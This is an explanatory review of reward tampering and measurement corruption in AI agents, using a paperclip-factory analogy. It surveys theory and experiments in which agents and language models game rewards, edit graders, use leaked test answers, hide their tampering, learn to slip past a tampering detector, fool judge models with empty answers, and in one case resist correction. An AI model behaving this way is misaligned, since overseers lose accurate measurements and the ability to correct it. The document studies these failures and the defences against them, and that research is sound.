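Everitt and colleagues then prove a positive result. They assume that some states, possibly none, are known to be safe, that at most q of the others are corrupt, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward in at least one of two ways:

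- from a safe state
- from more than 2q states

The second condition works by majority vote. If 2q + 1 states provide a report and at most q of the reports are false, at least q + 1 are true. True reports all agree, so they form the majority. Three reports are enough if one state is corrupt, and five are enough if two are. Fewer are sometimes enough. When at most one state is corrupt and two reports agree, both must be right, but if they disagree, the agent can't tell which is right.

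In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state has only one report, which comes from the state itself. Unless every state is safe, the condition therefore requires 1 > 2q, which is true only when q is zero, meaning that nothing is corrupt.

All the reports must concern the same thing. The other twenty firms count their own products rather than this factory's paperclips, so their reports don't help satisfy the 2q condition. A single weighing at the customer's warehouse could be enough if the agent can't interfere there. The theorem assumes such a place is safe, so somebody still has to keep the agent away from the scales.

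An agent can also learn the true reward without pursuing it. Everitt and colleagues show that average regret falls to zero for the agent that aims at true reward. If an agent instead maximises whatever reward it receives, its developer would need to calculate that reward from the vote.

### Three counters and a common flaw

Real counters don't come with a guarantee that at most q of them are wrong. They fail some of the time, and what matters is whether they fail together. Suppose the factory installs three counters, each wrong 10% of the time, and pays by majority vote. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

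3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that the three counters come from different firms but all use the same vision module, and that half of each counter's failure rate comes from a flaw in it. The flaw appears 5% of the time and makes every counter wrong at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. During the other 95%, each counter fails independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its total failure rate at 10%. The chance of a wrong majority is then

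0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 0.058.

| Arrangement | Majority wrong | All wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three counters, independent failures | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Three counters, half of the failure rate from a common flaw | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Five counters, independent failures | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Five counters, half of the failure rate from a common flaw | 5.1% | 5.0% |

The common flaw makes a unanimous error fifty times as likely with three counters. Adding two more barely helps, because no number of counters can bring the failure rate below 5%. The 50% share is invented, and how often real AI models make the same errors has to be measured.

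These figures also assume that failures happen by chance, but an agent may look for them. The percentages can be read as the share of possible belt arrangements that fool the counters. If failures are independent, one arrangement in a thousand fools all three, so an agent that can try a thousand unrelated arrangements has about a 63% chance of finding one that works. With the common flaw, it has about the same chance after only twenty tries.

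Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a general version of this problem in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on. A measure can track what people want in ordinary cases and then stop, often without warning, when an agent pushes it to extremes. The module's good record on other firms' screws and pills is therefore little evidence that it will correctly count an object that an agent has shaped to be miscounted.

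Everitt and colleagues make a similar point in the 2017 paper, where the corrupt states in their examples are exactly the ones the agent prefers. They suggest that the agent pick at random from the many states with a high observed reward, instead of choosing the state with the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and honest high rewards are common, this *quantilising* agent loses at most about 0.06 of true reward per step. Picking at random would bring no benefit if corruption were scattered at random.

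### Agents that judge plans by their present goals

Another remedy changes how the agent plans, so that it has no incentive to tamper. Demski and Garrabrant, who credit the idea to Daniel Dewey, explain it with a box that issues rewards. An agent that aims for a high output from the box has a reason to break into it. The agent can instead use the box as it currently works to score the expected outcome of each plan, then choose the plan with the highest score. Breaking into the box then scores badly, because the current box doesn't reward it.

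Steve Omohundro's example, which Yampolskiy quotes, is a machine whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible and which keeps a tally of its wins in memory. It could raise the tally without winning any games. But if it has a correct model of what chess and winning are, it will predict that a version of itself that spends its time raising the tally will win fewer games, so it has a reason to avoid becoming that version.

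Everitt and colleagues trace the current-goal approach to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. An ordinary agent scores each future state with the reward function in force at that time, whereas a current-goal agent scores all future states with the function in force now. It therefore gains nothing by later installing a function that gives higher rewards.

A small game illustrates the difference. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting a user corrects the mistake, and standing on certain squares lets the agent change the rewards itself. An ordinary agent changes the reward function to reward both objects and collects everything. A current-goal agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids both the user and the squares, and keeps collecting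 rocks. One that ignores this effect when planning doesn't avoid the user or touch the squares, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended. So a current-goal agent that leaves its reward function alone may still resist correction, depending on whether its planning accounts for changes to its own later behaviour.

These results require the reward function to be private, meaning that changing it has no direct effect on the rest of the world. Changing a shared module at its common source breaks this condition, because it also alters the counts at twenty other firms. If learning agents run those firms' machines, the change may also alter what those agents do. That might help the factory's agent, for example if its competitors then bought less wire. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* raises the related concern that agents working alongside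 each other may have incentives to manipulate one another's reward functions. Sharing a component can therefore add an incentive to tamper with it.

Holtman designs a current-goal agent for a factory whose staff can type a new reward function into a terminal. In his example, an ordinary agent can either make ten paperclips or type in a function that gives a reward of 10^10000, and it types in the function. Holtman's agent plans as if the function now on the terminal will stay in force whatever anyone types later, so it gains nothing by controlling the terminal's signal. It may still take the terminal apart to make paperclips from the metal. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping scrap metal nearby that is easier to get. His design does not settle how to stop any second agent that the first one builds.

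None of this removes the incentive to use a photograph. If an agent judges its plans by applying today's vision module to the pictures it expects to receive, a picture of a full belt still gets a high score. Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that an agent can avoid such self-delusion if its goals refer to its model of the world and not to its observations, since the model of an agent that has taped up a photograph still represents the belt behind it as empty.

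Everitt and colleagues examine a version in which the reward function takes the agent's beliefs as its input. It works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs. One agent might store 90% confidence that the belt is full as (0.9, 0.1), and another might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first would reward the second for believing the belt is empty. This requirement fits poorly with third-party components. A vision module can serve twenty-one firms because they all send it pictures, but a program that reads an agent's beliefs has to suit that agent, and may need changing whenever the agent's model of the world changes.

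Yampolskiy doubts that agents with fixed goals would stay safe in practice. An agent can reject a harmful change to itself only if it predicts the effects correctly, and it can't predict everything. He argues that an agent that judged such changes with 99% accuracy would go astray almost at once if it made trillions of decisions per second. This calculation overstates the danger, because few decisions involve rewriting the agent's goals and some errors would lead it to reject a harmless change. But if each change carried a 1% risk of a dangerous mistake, the agent would still have only a 37% chance of making a hundred changes safely. Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might conclude that its real aim was to fulfil goals in general, and switch to easier ones.

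### When the agent has to learn its goal

Current-goal planning also requires developers to give the agent the right goal. They often can't write that goal down, so they teach it with rewards. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would then face an ambiguity it can't resolve in the designers' favour.

Suppose the factory's agent has always received more points when it made more clips. It could conclude that the goal is to make clips or that the goal is to receive points. A shift with many clips and no points would count against the first conclusion, but no pattern of rewards could count against the second, which defines the reward as whatever the agent receives. If the agent takes the second conclusion seriously, it has a reason to interfere with how its points arrive. Buying a more accurate module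 from a specialist firm would not help, because the better the count matches the clips, the less evidence the agent has to tell the two conclusions apart.

Cohen and colleagues say their argument needs a few assumptions, including that the agent plans in an unfamiliar environment towards a goal it has learned. They discuss possible remedies, such as agents that plan only for the short term, imitate people or avoid risk, but have concerns about each. In an article for The Decoder, they conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

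Critics question whether trained agents pursue reward at all. Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* covers whether such agents really optimise reward and whether AI models "get reward" in the relevant sense. Training might produce an agent that wants reward, or one that has only acquired a habit that was rewarded, such as bending wire.

The objection also limits the dominance lemma, which identifies the best policy for a reward-maximising agent but does not show that training will find it. If an agent has never written to the counter, training has had no chance to reward and strengthen that behaviour.

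## Experiments that move the measurement out of the agent's reach

The dominance lemma implies that a reward-maximising agent does best to tamper whenever it can. Experiments can show whether trained agents do tamper, and how much changes when developers put the measurement chain out of the agents' reach.

### Gridworlds

Each world in *AI Safety Gridworlds* has a visible score that the agent learns from and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. In the tomato world, every watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at each step, so an agent doing the job properly has to keep walking round the plants. One square makes every tomato look watered, which represents putting a bucket over the agent's head. An agent that stays there gets the maximum visible score while the tomatoes dry out. Two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, both learned to use this square when trained for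 a million steps.

In another of the worlds, a supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent loses 30 points for taking a forbidden short cut only if he is there. Both algorithms learned to take the short cut whenever he was away, so an honest monitor deterred them only while he was present.

The paper itself raises the objection that an agent trained only on its reward has no way to learn that the bucket doesn't water the tomatoes. The tomato result therefore shows what this kind of training produces, but it is weak evidence about agents that understand what watering a tomato means.

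Language models do have that sort of background knowledge. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four of them text versions of the worlds without training them on those worlds. In the tomato world, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the visible score and 3.4 on the hidden one. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both, so it showed no sign of using the bucket. The best possible hidden score is about 15, however, so it didn't water many tomatoes either.

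The prompts did not state the goal, so some of these models may have misunderstood the task. In a boat race where an agent can collect points by stepping back and forth instead of completing laps, stating the goal raised Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score from −9 to 22. A related model that reasons at length before acting reached a hidden score of 48 without being told the goal. Misunderstanding can also look like good behaviour, as in a world that tests whether agents resist interruption, where the reasoning model scored well because it mistook the interruption square for an object to pick up. When Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew.

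None of these tests includes a tomato world without the bucket, so they can't show how much of the behaviour depends on access.

### A reward stored in movable blocks

In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a three-dimensional world with no protected channel for rewards. A program represents each reward as the distance between two blocks in the world, and the agent reads the reward from that distance. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one of them falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies every reading from then on. The intended way to score is to collect apples. Small ones are worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10.

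*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this world to compare an agent trained on the readings from the blocks with a similar agent trained on rewards that bypassed the blocks, a comparison the gridworlds lack. The first agent tampered in 78% of episodes and averaged a true score of 1.0. The second disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes and averaged 14.8. It had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is a fair estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident.

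Both agents had the same reward function, written by the same people, so authorship can't explain the difference. The first agent's tampering rate varied by about 20 points between training runs, much less than the 72-point gap.

The researchers also trained a neural network to monitor the agent for tampering. They reduced the agent's reward when the network flagged tampering, and ended the episode when the network's estimated probability of tampering passed 50%. The detector caught all tampering by an agent that had never trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to alternate between the blocks, shifting each a little at a time, and tampered without triggering a shutdown in 46% of episodes. The detector gained nothing from a higher score and had an excellent record, but it failed because the agent had a great deal of practice at getting past it. A vision module's good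 record at other firms would be no better protection against an agent with similar practice.

Decoupled feedback worked better. In the version that Uesato and colleagues call decoupled approval, a supervisor rates proposed actions, taking their long-term consequences into account. At each step, the agent independently picks two actions from the same policy. It carries out one, the supervisor rates the other, and the agent learns only from that rating.

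A small example shows why this removes the incentive. Suppose the supervisor rates bending wire at 8 and pressing a button at 2, but pressing the button adds 100 to the next rating. If the supervisor rates the action the agent just took, pressing the button gets 102 and bending wire gets 8. Now suppose the ratings are decoupled and the agent presses the button half the time. Each action's rating then gets the extra 100 points half the time, so bending wire averages 58 and pressing the button averages 52. Bending wire leads by 6, as it would if the button did nothing.

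| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from the detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that bypassed the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval itself. An agent that maximises only the rating of its next action has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks, although it still grabs them if it happens to pass them. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the accidental level. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling helped less, reducing the tampering rate from 26% to 12%.

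The proof behind the method assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. A photograph over the factory's lens breaks that assumption because it replaces the count instead of adding to it. If every action then gets the same rating, the agent learns nothing. Editing the vision module so that it favours the edit would also break the assumption. The experiment's supervisor was also unusually good, since it was a neural network trained on the true rewards.

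Kumar and colleagues expect accidental tampering to be harder to avoid when the measurement is made out of things the agent has to handle for its work, because honest behaviour and tampering then overlap. This counts against the idea that an agent will look after equipment it needs. The agent may have good reasons to keep adjusting a camera that both guides the paperclip machine and feeds the count, and training would reinforce any adjustment that happened to raise the count.

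### Language models and their own grades

An agent that can tamper with its measurement doesn't always do so. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that each offered a way to cheat. The first rewarded it for echoing a user's political views, and later ones rewarded it for things like altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model a version of its own training code, where it could edit the function that set its reward. No earlier task had trained it to do this.

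The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and hid the tampering in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials, though the same rate would have produced about 137 cases. Since both models had the same access, their earlier training must explain the difference. Training the first model not to flatter users substantially reduced its tampering but did not eliminate it.

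The set-up favoured tampering, because the researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and let it plan on a scratchpad it was told nobody would oversee. Anthropic made no claim about how often the models of the time would tamper in ordinary use. The result does show that being able to tamper is separate from being inclined to, so if a factory's agent has never touched the counter, the counter may be secure or the agent may just not have tried.

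Africa and Ting varied access instead. They trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, classify film reviews as positive or negative, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each model trained under three arrangements:

- the model graded its own answer, and the grade was its reward
- the model graded its own answer, but its reward came from an external measure of accuracy
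- the model gave no grade, and its reward came from the external measure

The first two arrangements used the same prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of making the grade count. On summaries, when Llama set its own reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, but accuracy was only about 0.05. With only the external measure, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

Some overconfidence remained when the grade had no effect. On summaries, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it wasn't, so the link to reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. Part of the remaining 0.55 may come from how Africa and Ting measured accuracy. They used ROUGE, a standard formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference version, and a good summary in different words can get a low score. On arithmetic and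 film reviews, where right and wrong are clear, the inflation almost vanished or turned negative when the grade wasn't the reward.

Models that tampered didn't always stop doing the work. Mistral kept getting about 75% of its sums right while it inflated its grades, so a factory's production could stay steady even when the reported count is false.

Africa and Ting warn that breaking the link between a model's self-assessment and its reward may not be enough for more capable models. If people use the self-assessment to decide whether to deploy the model, it could still have a reason to inflate its grades.

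### Locking the grader

Coding agents often work in the same folder as their grader, the program that scores their work. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) describes a test built around this arrangement. The agents had to improve models that predict credit risk, classify small photographs and judge the sentiment of sentences. An agent could cheat by editing the grader or by leakage, which means training its model on the grader's test data.

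Atinafu and Cohen tried two defences, separately and together. Evaluator locking computes the score with a clean copy of the grader that the agent can't edit. The other defence blocks access to the test data during training. They tested these defences on scripted attackers, which always tried both kinds of cheating, and on "natural" agents, which were told to improve the score but not told to cheat.

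| Defence | Scripted tampering succeeds | Scripted leakage succeeds | Natural agents' tampering succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Locked grader | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Blocked test data | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 50% tampering rate may come from averaging one agent design that always edited the grader with another that never did. The rate is exactly 50% for both language models in the study, and each figure pools two designs of natural agent that ran equally often. Atinafu and Cohen don't report the designs separately, so the 50% doesn't show that any given agent has an even chance of tampering. The language models were also small and dated, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

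The zero for the locked grader is partly guaranteed by the test's design. An agent can still edit the copy of the grader in its folder, but the test ignores that copy and reports the score from the clean one, so the reported score can't differ from the clean grader's score. The zero is therefore evidence that the lock works as designed, not a finding about how agents behave. Locking is still just as useful to a developer.

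The clean copy and the editable copy were the same program, by the same author, and the clean one had no additional users. Moving the program out of the agent's reach was enough to stop edits from changing the score, so the protection did not come from who wrote the program or how many people used it.

Locking the grader did not prevent leakage. The scripted attackers trained on the test data in every episode with a locked grader, and the grader then correctly computed a score that no longer measured what it was supposed to. The logs recorded no leakage attempts by the natural agents, although they could miss files that an agent opened through a separate process. However, NIST reports that the company Scale AI caught models using internet search to find the answers to benchmark questions. A locked grader would have accepted those answers. Scores fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging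 Face, a site that hosts many of the benchmarks.

Locking also lengthened the natural agents' median running time by about 25–31%, mainly because they triggered many more evaluations. Both defences together added only about 2% to the running time of a control agent that changed nothing.

### Removing the loophole or forbidding it

Developers who can't rebuild their tests may instead tell the agent not to cheat. Two recent benchmarks allow a rough comparison of these approaches.

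Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The tasks could be solved honestly, but they also offered shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers. OpenAI's o3 found a file listing the answers in a metadata folder beside the log and copied them. With the folder removed, it searched the log honestly.

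Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks. The highest rates were 11.8% of runs for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but much less reinforcement learning, cheated in only 0.6%. The two DeepSeek models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison suggests that reinforcement learning increases cheating but doesn't isolate its effect.

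Thaman then hardened the tests in four ways. Each change, made alone, lowered the average exploit rate from 6.5%:

- to 3.8%, by running the grader outside the agent's workspace with strict checks on what it accepts
- to 4.1%, by removing files the agent didn't need
- to 4.4%, by verifying each step of the work
- to 5.2%, by varying intermediate outputs from one run to the next

All four measures together brought the cheating rate down to 0.8%. If each had reduced cheating independently of the others, the rate would have been about 1.3%, so the measures seem to cover different loopholes. As with the locked grader, some of this reduction is automatic, since an agent can't read a file that isn't there. The agents' success rate is more informative. It hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, which suggests that many of them could do the work honestly and had taken the shortcut because it was available.

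Every model cheated more often on harder versions of the tasks. The rate rose from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. The increases for the models that cheated least are too small to confirm individually, but the rate rose for all 13. An agent's clean record on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on hard ones.

The other approach leaves the loophole open and varies the instructions. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games, such as a hidden file with the answer to a Wordle puzzle, and had a program record when an agent used one. Across 12 models, the average rate of hacking ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Forbidding the agents to hack reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and threatening to replace an agent that lost made little difference. In a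 series of ten Wordle games, a model that had hacked once almost always did it again.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a public benchmark of practical computer work. They copied each task's reference solution and tests into a folder called "admin" and recorded every attempt to open those files. They then tested five models under five sets of instructions.

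| Model | No warning | "Avoid any hacking vulnerability" | "Avoid any information leak" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

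*The column headings paraphrase the instructions.*

The first column probably overstates dishonesty. The notice in the folder only explains what the files are for, although Roth and colleagues describe it as a sign to keep out. An agent with no other warning might reasonably treat the files as part of the material. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to start again without them.

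The second column is the most realistic, because developers seldom know which loophole an agent will find. A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models but raised it for Gemini. Thaman's hardening removed about 88% of the cheating, but it was tested with different models and tasks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Naming the folder stopped three of the models completely. GLM-5.2 instead ran the scripts in the folder, reasoning that the instruction forbade reading them but not running them. A developer who knows which folder to name could usually move it out of the agent's reach instead.

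These percentages apply to particular temptations and don't measure a model's general honesty. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on a second benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, so that only cheating can pass them. All four cheated in 78–100% of cases. On a third benchmark, none of them cheated more than 2% of the time. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated the most on the Terminal Bench tasks and the least on the benchmark with contradictory instructions and tests.

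### The missing comparison

Each of these experiments varies the agent's access, training, task or instructions, but none varies what the builder of the measurement stands to gain or how many other people use the measurement.

Terminal Bench happens to come closest to the factory's arrangement, because outside authors wrote its tests and many developers rely on them. That didn't stop the five models from opening the planted copies in 23–48% of runs when they had no warning. But Roth and colleagues had no matching set of private, home-made tests, so it's unknown whether outside authorship and shared use affected the rate.

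The tampering in these studies is also local. Agents stand in a bucket, move blocks, inflate a grade or edit a file in their own workspace. No experiment lets an agent alter a shared source and then gives the altered version to other users, so the argument that they would notice is untested.

Modest changes to Atinafu and Cohen's setup would fill the gap. Every agent would get the same editable grader, but a note would describe it to some agents as their own team's script and to others as an outside package that twenty laboratories use. A second experiment would let agents edit the shared source, and would vary how many others use it and how those users can report faults. A third would pay the grader's maintainers a flat fee in some runs and a fee proportional to the agent's score in others.

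The number of episodes needed would depend on how often agents tamper. If the usual rate is 50%, researchers would need just under 400 episodes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% at the 5% significance level. Atinafu and Cohen ran 240 natural episodes for each combination of model and defence, so this is feasible. If tampering is as rare as in Anthropic's experiment, detecting even a halving of the rate would take about 34,000 episodes in each group.

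## Experiments on fooling sensors and cross-checking several of them

A locked grader stops an agent from editing its score, but the agent can still show the grader something misleading. A robot hand did this in a 2017 experiment where people judged its work from video.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to teach agents tasks that people can recognise but can't easily put into a formula, such as a backflip. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. A neural network learns to predict the person's choices, and the agent trains on those predictions. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

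The camera was unaltered and accurately recorded what was in front of it, and the raters had nothing to gain from a wrong answer. The trick worked because a flat picture carries little information about depth. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to judge. The robot needn't have understood anything about cameras or people, since training strengthens whatever movement earns good ratings. A paperclip machine could learn something similar without a photograph. If the vision module counts a clip that lands at a certain angle as two, training will favour dropping clips at that angle.

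### Judges that accept empty answers

Language models now do much of this kind of grading. Commonly, a judge model receives a question, the correct answer and an agent's response, and returns yes or no. The agent earns a point for each yes.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a weakness in this arrangement when one of their training runs went wrong. The model being trained stopped solving problems and instead submitted a few words that contained no solution, which the judge kept accepting. The researchers then tested ten such responses on a range of judges. The table shows the results for one set of questions from many subjects.

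| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Most successful empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Every judge was given the correct answer, so none needed to solve the problem. The larger Qwen model still accepted more than five times as many empty answers as the smaller one. GPT-4o, which researchers often use as the standard for assessing other judges, also accepted empty answers. Even o1 accepted one of the empty answers 10.8% of the time on a set of open-ended questions. Majority voting did not reliably help and sometimes made the results worse.

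A judge can grade ordinary work well and still have a weakness like this. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of how agents respond to computer break-ins, compared three newer judges' scores with a security expert's. The judges' scores were within one point of the expert's at 98% of the checkpoints. This is good evidence about answers that agents write in earnest, but weak evidence about answers that training has shaped to please the judge.

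Consistency is also weak evidence that a judge is accurate. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge agreed with itself 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. If an agent trains against a judge, consistent errors are worse than random ones, because random errors tend to average out over many grades, while the agent can learn to exploit consistent ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives the example of judges that overrate tidy, well-commented code and underrate faults that appear only when the code runs.

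Outsiders can also attack judges. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, covers attacks in which the attacker controls one candidate answer and knows nothing about the others. Some attacks work on several models, but one type, tuned to a particular model's internals, failed on other models. This favours using a variety of judges, because if every factory uses the same one, an attack that fools it can work everywhere.

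### Several sensors on one outcome

If an agent can fool one sensor, the factory could install three: the camera, a scale under the belt and a meter on the wire feed. The agent then has to fool all three, and a clumsy attempt will leave their readings inconsistent.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where skillful tampering makes every sensor give the same false reading. It examines whether a language model that can predict the readings also contains enough information to tell a real success from a fake one.

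The simplest examples are short computer programs about a vault that holds a diamond. A robber and a protector each take some actions, and three lines of code then measure the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake success, the protector rewrites the vault's code so that it reports the right shine and description, and the robber then takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard. All three measurements pass even though the diamond is gone.

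The researchers built three other datasets on the same plan.

| Dataset | The fact that matters | Measurements | How the detection methods did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | Shine, hardness, printed description | Four methods clearly beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Will an AI in a story meet its profit target? | The bank's website, a call to the bank, transaction records | Three methods beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
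| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features of a rewritten version | Two methods beat the baselines but fell short of the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Five to ten tests | The baselines beat the new methods, and all of them did badly |

Each dataset has an easy part, where the measurements always match the truth, and a hard part, where they sometimes don't. The easy part represents a period when the overseers understand everything the agent does and can rule out tampering. The model is trained on all the measurements but not on the true answers for the hard part. It then scores hard examples in which every measurement passed. The result is the chance that a randomly chosen real success scores higher than a randomly chosen fake, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. A model trained on the true answers provides an upper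 bound.

One baseline trains the model on the easy part alone. Another trains it to predict every measurement and hopes it will be less confident about the fakes. Roger and colleagues compared these with four other methods, the first three of which use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity:

- train the probe on examples where the measurements disagree, so that it learns what tampering looks like
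- train the probe to separate easy successes from hard ones, and treat the oddest as fakes
- erase the information about whether all the measurements passed, then teach the probe to recognise success from the easy examples
- leave the hard examples in which everything passed out of the training of the model's overall verdict

The first of these was the best on the stories and did notably better than the baselines on the text properties. It is also the only probe that makes use of having several measurements. Roger and colleagues write in one place that no method came close to the ceiling on the diamond dataset and in another that four did, so it's safest to conclude only that the methods helped there.

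Detection failed only on function correctness, the most realistic of the four datasets. Roger and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's poor predictions of both the test results and whether the programs were correct. Their models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. Current models would predict the tests far better, but they might still fail to separate real successes from fakes.

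Looking for disagreement between sensors means learning from attempts that fooled some sensors but not others, and a competent agent may leave very few of those. Better models won't remove this limitation. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that two of their datasets, the text properties and the programs, contain no strong evidence left by failed tampering, and they consider those datasets much less realistic as a result.

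More basically, several reliable measurements may not exist for the tasks that matter most. Paperclips are an easy case, because the factory can film them, weigh them and ask the customer. A developer who wants to know whether an agent's research plan is good may have only one expert's opinion, and a second expert who reads the same report adds little. Even the checks in the stories are less separate than they look, because the website, the phone call and the transaction list all depend on the bank's records. An agent that could alter those records might pass all three checks.

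The vault has a similar weak point, because it reports all three of its measurements through Python's print command, and some of the examples replace built-in commands like it. Adding sensors helps to the extent that they fail for different reasons, so a scale and a camera from the same supplier could be a better pair than two cameras from rival firms.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Using several models instead of several sensors may add little independence if the models all learn from the same source. Christiano and colleagues averaged several predictors, each trained on a different sample of the comparisons. But people had supplied all the comparisons, so a picture that fooled them would have misled every predictor.

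In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of what reward models have in common. These models learn from human comparisons and then score new answers. The researchers trained five language models from scratch, differing only in the random seed that set their starting values and the sample of text they read. They then turned each one into five reward models, giving them 25 for each task and size, some of which shared their initial training and some of which didn't.

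On familiar material, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate. But when choosing the best of 16 new answers, two models with different initial training disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared their initial training with the one choosing tended to score its choices too highly.

Combining five reward models worked better than using one, especially when the five had different initial training. On a task of summarising online posts, answers chosen by a single reward model beat those of the original system 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Combining five models with different initial training raised this to 90%. Combining five that shared their initial training achieved less than half of that gain, reaching 87.3%.

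Every combination of reward models rated some flaws as improvements. Systems trained to be helpful gave roughly half their answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original. Systems trained to be factual instead wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

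The human comparisons slightly favoured longer summaries, and the reward models exaggerated that preference. The human comparisons didn't favour lists, so the reward models' preference for lists must have come from somewhere else. It appeared in three of the five reward models and in the group's average, so a flaw can survive averaging even when some members don't have it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves in general that as a group grows, its independent errors cancel and the agent's behaviour converges on whatever bias the members share. The calculation with three counters showed the same effect for a flaw in a shared vision module.

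Still, Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models were all siblings. Models from rival companies might have less in common.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the two wrong answers matched. This avoids a problem with simpler measures of agreement, where two good models score high just by being right on most questions.

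| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
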